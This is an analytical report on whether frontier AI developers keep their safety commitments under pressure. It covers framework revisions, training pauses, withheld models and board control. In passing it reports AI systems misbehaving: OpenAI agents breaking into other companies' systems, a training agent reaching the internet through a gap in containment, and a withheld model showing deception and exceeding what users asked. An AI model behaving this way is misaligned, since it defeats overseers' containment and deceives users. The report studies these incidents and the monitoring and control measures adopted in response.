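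The companies are mostly right about openness. Anthropic explained its change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened commitments without a clear justification. An outsider is much better off being told that a promise has been withdrawn than discovering it in a crisis. But a company that can withdraw any promise by announcing the withdrawal has promised only to give notice. Anthropic's notice could be very short, because it commits only to publishing a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

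Critics say Anthropic won't stop alone in a close race, and Anthropic says it can't commit to doing so. In February 2026, forecasters should have lowered their estimate of the chance that it would stop alone in such a race, whether or not the revision was a betrayal.

### What a breach predicts, and what a revision predicts

Counting every weakened promise as one more failure loses information. A company that ignores a rule it still has is behaving differently from one that changes the rule, and the timing of the change also matters.

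Grok 4's missing model card was a breach, if a draft counts as a promise. A breach suggests that nobody inside the company could enforce the rule, or that nobody was tracking it. Both problems tend to spread to other rules of similar importance. A breach is weaker evidence about much more important rules, because senior managers may pay attention to those.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is an example of a revision before a test. When OpenAI added it, the company said even its most advanced models were not yet capable of causing severe harm in areas like biology or hacking, so the rules at issue were not yet restricting anything. An organization that intends to keep its word might make such a change after noticing that it had promised too much. The best prediction is that the company will use the freedom the clause gives it. Its remaining promises may even have become slightly more credible,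 since it kept them when it had a chance to drop them.

xAI loosened its rules during a test, by removing limits that its newest model had already exceeded. NASA did much the same when it raised the amount of damage it would accept on the shuttle. Anthropic has a milder case on its record. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic could say that the original wording had been stricter than it intended. But a company that adjusts a limit when a model reaches it will probably do so again.

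Companies can also tighten their rules during a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities, its highest danger level, until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

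OpenAI accepted a considerable expense and paused some of its training that summer. It also wrote the standard for a Critical model when it already had such a model and wanted to release it. The old rule allowed this, because it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to turn its new training practices into rules. The episode suggests that OpenAI will pay for extra protection when a model frightens it, but will look for a way to go ahead rather than stop for long.

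| What the company did | Clearest example | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule it still had | xAI, Grok 4's missing card | More breaches of rules that matter about as much |
| Loosened a rule before a test | OpenAI, the clause about rivals | It will use the new freedom when a rival gives it a reason |
| Loosened a rule during a test | xAI, the missing limits | It will move other limits when its models reach them |
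| Tightened its safeguards during a test | OpenAI, Astra | It will pay for more protection and still go ahead |

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's February revision came before a test or during one. By the company's account, it came before any test. But six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic described a model called Mythos that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A developer usually knows what its next model can do well before outsiders do, so Anthropic may already have been facing a test when it made the revision, even if outsiders couldn't see one. Unless documents emerge showing what Anthropic's leaders expected in February, a forecaster should treat the revision as an intermediate case.

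The timing of a revision can make a large difference to the forecast. In the earlier example, holders and benders were equally common, and a forecaster with no record put the chance of good conduct in crunch time at 33%. Suppose 30% of holders and 50% of benders would loosen a burdensome promise well before a test. Learning that a company has done so lowers the forecast to about 26%. Suppose also that only 5% of holders, but 40% of benders, would loosen it once a model had reached the limit. Learning that a company has done that instead lowers the forecast from 33% to about 11%. These percentages are guesses, but the second kind of revision is very likely a considerably worse sign than the first.

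The law may now push companies to change rules they expect to break, rather than break them. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California and European Union requirements. A million dollars is little to a company with billions in revenue, but a finding that it broke the law could hurt more than the fine. A forecaster who counts only breaches could therefore see the record improve while the promises get weaker, so she should keep the old versions of each framework and compare what they required.

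## AI developers' refusals, pauses and withheld models

The large developers have loosened many of their written promises, but Anthropic and OpenAI have turned down money, stopped work and held back models. Some of these acts are weak evidence of restraint. A company that gives way under pressure might have done the same for publicity, because an incident left it little choice, or because it lacked the computing power to go ahead.

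| Episode | Trigger | How long | Cost | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its first Claude, 2022 | Doubts about a new technology | About six months | Perhaps the chance to launch before ChatGPT | Nobody knew yet what a chatbot was worth |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | A demand to drop two limits on military use | Three days to decide, then months in court | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a government blacklisting | Standing with staff and customers |
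| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | A serious incident and a model with dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Delayed research and extra computing | The incident left it little choice |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A smaller incident | 11 days | An abandoned training run and more delay | The same |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Bad results in its own tests | For good, though a successor came out in November | An October launch | Customers would have disliked the faults too |
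| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | No single incident | At least six weeks | A large part of a typical lead | Publicity, or computing power that was not ready |

### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not open it to the public until March 2023. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, Amodei said Anthropic held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and whether it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture.

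Anthropic probably expected to lose much less by waiting than it appears to have lost in hindsight. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, but its success surprised even OpenAI. A young company without the chips or staff to serve millions of people might have waited anyway. The account also comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who gave it years later when asked whether the company's mission was just marketing.

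Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the model in 2022, so the company could expect little credit for holding it back, which counts in its favor. The episode is reasonable evidence about Anthropic's founders, but much weaker evidence about a listed company with thousands of staff and several close rivals.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no plans for either forbidden use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful things the military may do.

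On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the evening of 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using its products in their work for the department. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

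Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. In a parallel case in Washington, an appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the label while it considered the case.

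The contract alone would have been a weak test of how Anthropic acts under pressure, because the whole contract was worth less than 2% of the company's annual revenue, then about $14 billion. The threatened label could have cost Anthropic far more, and the company knew about the threat when it refused.

The refusal also had benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days, and some of Anthropic's staff might have left if it had given in. Its leaders could have foreseen some of this goodwill, but they could hardly have been confident that it would make up for a fight with the federal government. Anthropic grew quickly enough to go public in November, so the damage was probably smaller than it had feared. A forecaster should judge the refusal by what the company could expect in February, and by that standard it is among the best evidence that any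 AI developer will accept a large loss to keep a rule.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, usually after its own safeguards had failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI used these failures to design new tests.

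The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, was more serious. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped its research models from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

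Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI as shifting resources toward safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. Both descriptions are accurate, since OpenAI had halted some kinds of training but continued other research and work on its products.

#### The September pause

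On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet through a gap in the company's restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then widened the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case for the run had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and retesting its defenses.

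The pause lasted until 1 October. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services kept running, and the company decided never to restart the run in which the incident happened, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also warned that it might pause again as its models improved.

The time OpenAI took to stop the run may be the most informative detail. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under procedures OpenAI adopted in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm and must otherwise pause the run immediately. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that in September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.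 If the August rule covered this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also set out a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI says it will halt training or withhold the model if the evidence of safety is inadequate. The faster control is an improvement, but the delay in September may have come from people deciding whether to use the control they already had.

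#### How much the pauses prove

OpenAI's pause after its agents attacked another company is weak evidence that it holds firm under pressure. It needed to find and fix the flaw whatever its leaders thought about safety, and regulators, customers and its own staff were watching. Suppose 95% of companies that hold firm under pressure would have paused in that situation, and 80% of those that give way. The pause would then raise the probability that OpenAI holds firm from 50% to only 54%.

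OpenAI went beyond the minimum by keeping its largest run on hold after the two-week pause ended and accepting a permanent increase in its computing costs for monitoring. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company says the September pause hurt its competitive position. There is no sign that OpenAI paused because of a chip shortage, though a shortage could have made pausing less expensive, since a company can use idle training chips to serve customers.

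A forecaster can be fairly confident that OpenAI will pause for a week or two when its containment visibly fails. She should be much less confident that it will pause over a danger that has not yet caused an incident, because the July and September pauses both followed failures.

### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that question, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any public release. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

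The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Publicity is therefore a less likely motive than if OpenAI had announced the decision itself, although companies sometimes leak flattering news.

The commercial explanation is harder to dismiss. An assistant that misleads its users and does work they did not request is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might well have withheld it. A model that was excellent for customers but dangerous to everyone else would have been a harder test of whether the company would put safety before sales.

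OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went without its new flagship for roughly two to six weeks, depending on when in October it had meant to launch. It gave up fairly little by waiting, since it had other models to sell in the meantime. The quick replacement could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or that it was under pressure to release something before the end of the year. To tell which, an outsider would want to see both models' scores on the same deception tests, and whether OpenAI had changed the passing mark between them.

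Even so, the decision is close to the kind forecasters most want to predict. The developer had a finished model and a launch date, but did not launch after its own tests came out badly.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, Axios reported. Anthropic also had incidents that summer, though less severe ones. In response it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some of its training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. A company gives up less by pausing work it considers non-essential, so the training pause is weak evidence.

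On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.) He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

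*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) described how the company was using the delay. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, a count that may include engineers it had already moved. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computers to protect its models from theft. It would also wait 14 days before using any new model for research on improving later ones.

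Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as it did in three months of 2025.

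The true cost could be lower, because Anthropic delayed only pretraining and could keep improving and selling its existing models. The run might not have started in November anyway if some of Anthropic's new data centers were late or its researchers had not finished designing the model. An outsider could check this by finding out what Anthropic did with the chips it had reserved.

The timing also made the delay easier for Anthropic, which had raised $81 billion and begun trading on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. An announcement before the sale would have been a harder test, because a lower share price would have reduced the amount raised. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have caused the rise.

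Suppose that, without an incident, 40% of companies that hold firm under pressure would delay a major run, compared with 15% of companies that give way. Anthropic's delay would then raise the chance that it holds firm from 50% to 73%, a much larger change than OpenAI's pause after the July incident justified. But Amodei had called for slower development in September and needed to show that he meant it. If 30% of companies that give way would also delay in that position, the chance rises only to 57%. These percentages are guesses, and the result depends mainly on how much Anthropic expected to gain from being seen to slow down.

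### A test in progress since September

Within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower progress, as Berkowitz (2026) described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay an hour later and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

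Their companies have acted very differently since then.

| Company | What it has done since 12 September |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began working with outside evaluators inside the company, proposed legislation, and delayed its next pretraining run |
| OpenAI | Put off its stock-market debut, paused training after an incident, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, admitted outside evaluators, proposed common limits, and released GPT-6.2 Astra |
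| Google DeepMind | No comparable pause or withheld model appears to be public |
| SpaceXAI | No comparable pause or withheld model appears to be public |

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI may have held something back without announcing it. Until there is evidence that they did, a forecaster should give their leaders' statements very little weight, because leaders give up nothing by posting a sentence on social media.

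OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, giving up the money a listing would have raised. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private hands. A listing would have brought in shareholders with quarterly expectations, so the decision may reduce the pressure on OpenAI as well as show how it responds to pressure. The company could also have had financial reasons that Altman did not mention.

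#### What the sceptics say

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect established companies from competition) or an election stunt. The statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

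Sacks's challenge is useful because he named something the companies could do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman accepted the principle and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's six-week delay at least partly meets the challenge. OpenAI's September pause meets it less clearly because an incident caused the pause, but the company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when no law required it to.

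A more general objection is that "pacing" is too vague for a developer to fail at. Amodei wrote that it means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. Developers can always describe the time they took as adequate. In his November essay, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Nobody outside the company can check whether it has come to believe this, so the promise is nearly useless for forecasting.

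Commitments with specific numbers are more useful for prediction. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before a new model helps with research, and outsiders placed inside the company can verify that it does. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has accepted alone about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if every developer had to. This fits the policy it adopted in February. The company will slow down a little by itself, and says it would slow down much more if other developers did too.

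#### A shared limit

In October OpenAI promised concrete proposals for pacing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman had described to staff three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every developer to agree on one. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

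The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the scale Pachocki used, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models score below 0.8. He expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross a chosen limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that perplexity scores are not comparable between companies. Perplexity is an average per token (a word or part of one), and Anthropic cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 units. If one company cuts the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.67, so only the second appears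 to have crossed the limit. Measuring the error per letter would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the text. Pachocki's proposal does allow for other measurements alongside perplexity.

苏 (2026) reports in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again") that outsiders also suspected OpenAI of wanting a common limit to buy itself time. A common limit helps developers that are behind, because it stops the leader from pulling away. But a company that is behind may also be right about the danger. OpenAI's support for a limit would be better evidence of concern about that danger if the company still supported the limit when it was the first to reach it.

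Amodei argued in September that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic's six weeks would use between about a tenth and a quarter of that. Companies that endorse pacing are therefore likely to abandon it if a Chinese developer comes close to catching up.

### Why Anthropic held on one matter and gave way on another

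Anthropic's new policy, which no longer included a unilateral promise to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Within three days, under the same chief executive, the company weakened one safety promise because of competition and kept another despite government threats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes a similar mixture in Anthropic's wider record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

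Anthropic's argument about rivals cannot explain the difference by itself. The company said that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. The same reasoning applied to the Pentagon, which could turn to other suppliers and reached an agreement with OpenAI within a day. Yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, when it could have accepted them on the grounds that a careful supplier was better than a careless one.

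What Anthropic stood to lose may explain more. Refusing the Pentagon put a great deal of revenue at risk, but Anthropic could still train the best models. Pausing in a close race would risk its position at the front. Its whole strategy depends on that position, and a company with such a strategy will find it easier to give up a customer than its lead. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that it works less well for a company that is not leading, and that leading also speeds up the field.

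The two choices also differed in kind. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit specific uses by a specific hour, and Anthropic would have shared responsibility for whatever the military did with that permission. The pause promise concerned a risk that might never materialize and a level of danger that experts could dispute. People often refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even if somebody else will do it, yet are willing to add slightly to a risk that others are already creating. Anthropic's leaders may have reasoned this way, although that is speculation.

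Public reaction would have had the same effect. Many customers downloaded Claude to reward Anthropic for standing up to the government, but few would choose a company because it had stopped improving its product.

Two decisions are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would be a case where refusing a particular use endangered Anthropic's place at the front of the AI race, for example if a company that supplied most of its chips demanded that it allow the use. Refusing anyway would suggest that the nature of the act matters most, while giving in would suggest that Anthropic's position in the race does.

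The comparison is also not quite even, because Anthropic had to act with the Pentagon, whereas in the pause policy it changed what it said it would do later. In November it slowed down on its own for six weeks, which the policy did not require. Still, a forecaster should predict the two kinds of act separately. She has good reason to expect Anthropic to refuse a use of its models that it has publicly ruled out, but much less reason to expect it to stop for long while a careless rival is close behind.

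### A pause that could cost the lead for good

No pause so far has tested a company that was about to lose its lead permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic could each reasonably expect to catch up. OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for 11 days, and released a new flagship model in November. Anthropic expects to start its run in January with its rivals still within a few months of it.

In crunch time, a company that paused might never regain the lead. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as before, a company that paused for six weeks would give up about 14 months of progress at the old pace. A rival could use those weeks to build systems that improve themselves faster than anyone else's. The company's leaders would know, when deciding whether to pause, that they could lose nearly everything they had worked for.

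OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can stop when stopping does them little harm, which some developers have never done. Anthropic will face a somewhat harder test in January, because it has said it will extend its delay if its safety work is not good enough. If a rival launches a clearly better model over the winter and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be stronger evidence of how it behaves under pressure than any pause so far. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether the safety work was finished.

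## Finding out who decides in a crisis: boards, investors and staff

As far as outsiders know, managers ordered all the pauses of 2026. The pauses are evidence of what those managers will do, but they don't show whether anybody could have stopped the work if the managers had wanted to carry on. Somebody usually has the formal power to stop it, but a board may learn of the danger too late or be afraid to act, or the people who have to carry out its order may refuse.

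Suppose a board has an 80% chance of hearing about a dangerous release in time, a 60% chance of then voting to stop it, and a 50% chance of having that order obeyed. The board will stop the release only 24% of the time, even if its legal power is absolute. Outsiders can read about that power in company documents, but they seldom see a board try to use it. One exception came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its CEO, Sam Altman, and had to reinstate him within days.

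### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. A majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a warning or a meeting. Three directors had left that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough. The six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outsiders held no shares in the company. Microsoft, its largest investor, had no seat on the board.

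Around noon in California on Friday, 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had almost no notice. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

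On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever later testified that Anthropic was excited by the idea at first, but nothing came of it.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted to rehire them. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, as chief executive.

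On Monday, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. They could join the new team at Microsoft if they left. Fortune (2023) called Microsoft "clearly the power player". Sutskever signed the letter too, three days after voting to remove Altman.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman returned. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a new board. Its other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman stayed off the board at first and accepted an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

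#### Why the board lost

No court overturned the dismissal. The directors lost because they could not run OpenAI without its staff, whom Microsoft was ready to hire.

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. An investment firm was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares, including employees' shares, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. An employee who owned 0.01% of the company had shares worth $8.6 million on Friday morning that might have been worth very little by Sunday night. That employee had a good reason to sign the letter whether or not Altman had misled the board.

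But many may have signed out of loyalty, or because the directors never explained in any detail what Altman had done. Toner later said that employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the rest also risked being left at a nearly empty company.

Murati's case shows that we can infer little from support given under such pressure. She worked to bring Altman back that weekend. But in testimony that a jury heard in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, she said that Altman had told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

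At the same trial, Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had wanted to stabilize OpenAI and had planned to hire its staff only if necessary. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle who was right about Altman.

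#### What the crisis did not test

The 2023 crisis probably exaggerates how hard it would be for a board to block a release, because the directors were removing the chief executive, not trying to stop a model. If a board blocks one release, the staff keep their chief executive, their salaries and most of the value of their shares, so they have much less reason to revolt. But if the chief executive threatened to leave over the decision, the board would face the same fight as in 2023.

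The crisis also doesn't clearly show whether Altman would override a safety objection. Toner did complain that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, but the board's stated reason for firing him was a general lack of candor.

The case is now three years old and most of the directors are new. The financial stake that gave the staff their power remains and has grown. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and Sutskever, who has since left, put his stake at about $7 billion.

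### Who could stop a release or a training run

The table shows who holds the formal powers at three developers, based on their safety frameworks and governance documents and on OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

| Developer | Who normally decides | Who could overrule them | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, advised by a panel of senior staff | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, for releases; the Foundation itself, by replacing the company's directors | Largely the same people sit on both boards |
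| Anthropic | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, mainly by choosing directors | A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers |
| Google DeepMind | Its own managers and Google's | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Nobody independent of Alphabet has a vote |

No one has reported any of the bodies in the third column stopping a release or a training run against the managers' wishes, so a forecaster should treat them as untested.

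#### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The old nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 22.5% of the company to Microsoft's 23.3%, but it alone appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it, and the directors are supposed to consider only the mission when they decide on safety. On paper, these powers are stronger than those most companies give to anyone outside management.

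But Taylor chairs both boards. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chairman, also sat on the company's board. For one board to block a launch the other had approved, directors who sit on both would have to reverse their own decision.

The Foundation would also lose money by stopping a profitable model, whereas the outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no shares to lose. At the May valuation its stake was worth about $190 billion, so a decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $19 billion. Its directors could reasonably believe that the money would have done more good than the delay.

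The agreement with California expressly covers releases, but it covers training less directly, through the committee's general oversight of safety. This gap is significant if the most dangerous models are never released.

#### Anthropic after its share sale

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees cannot normally forbid a training run. To stop one, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule Amodei, or choose new directors who would. The new directors might face a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced.

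The trustees have a more direct say over risk reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing, because such reports need their approval. This check is useful because Anthropic is likely to point to its rivals' actions in a close race. But the trustees would be judging a report that the managers wrote, probably in a hurry.

Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's stock-market debut in November 2026 brought in many shareholders who bought mainly for the return and might support such a change after an expensive stop. The Trust's remaining protection depends on how large that majority must be and which shares count towards it. Forecasters should check both in the charter Anthropic filed for the share sale, and again whenever the company amends it.

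#### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils that review its most dangerous models, but if Alphabet's leaders disagreed with the councils, the leaders' decision would stand. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without Google granting it.

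Predictions of what Google DeepMind will do should therefore rely on Alphabet's record at least as much as on Demis Hassabis's beliefs. An advantage of this arrangement is that Alphabet earns enough from advertising to survive a long delay in AI. Its two founders could also stop a training run without winning over outside investors, though nobody knows whether they would want to.

### What departing staff alleged

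Employees sometimes see who really makes the decisions, and in 2026 several of them talked.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

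Coxon is a valuable witness because he had worked at two rival companies and criticized both. But his charge of "gambling" is very broad. It depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, so two people who agreed about everything Anthropic had done could still disagree about whether it was gambling.

David Robinson's account of OpenAI is easier to use. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

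Robinson also said that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get larger as the systems get more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

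Both can be right, since a company that fixes each failure is always strengthening its practices. Robinson's description implies that OpenAI will act more readily after something goes wrong than before it does. OpenAI's pauses in July and September fit that, but they don't independently confirm it, because he wrote the essay after both incidents. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests is a partial exception to this pattern.

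#### The Axios report of 24 November

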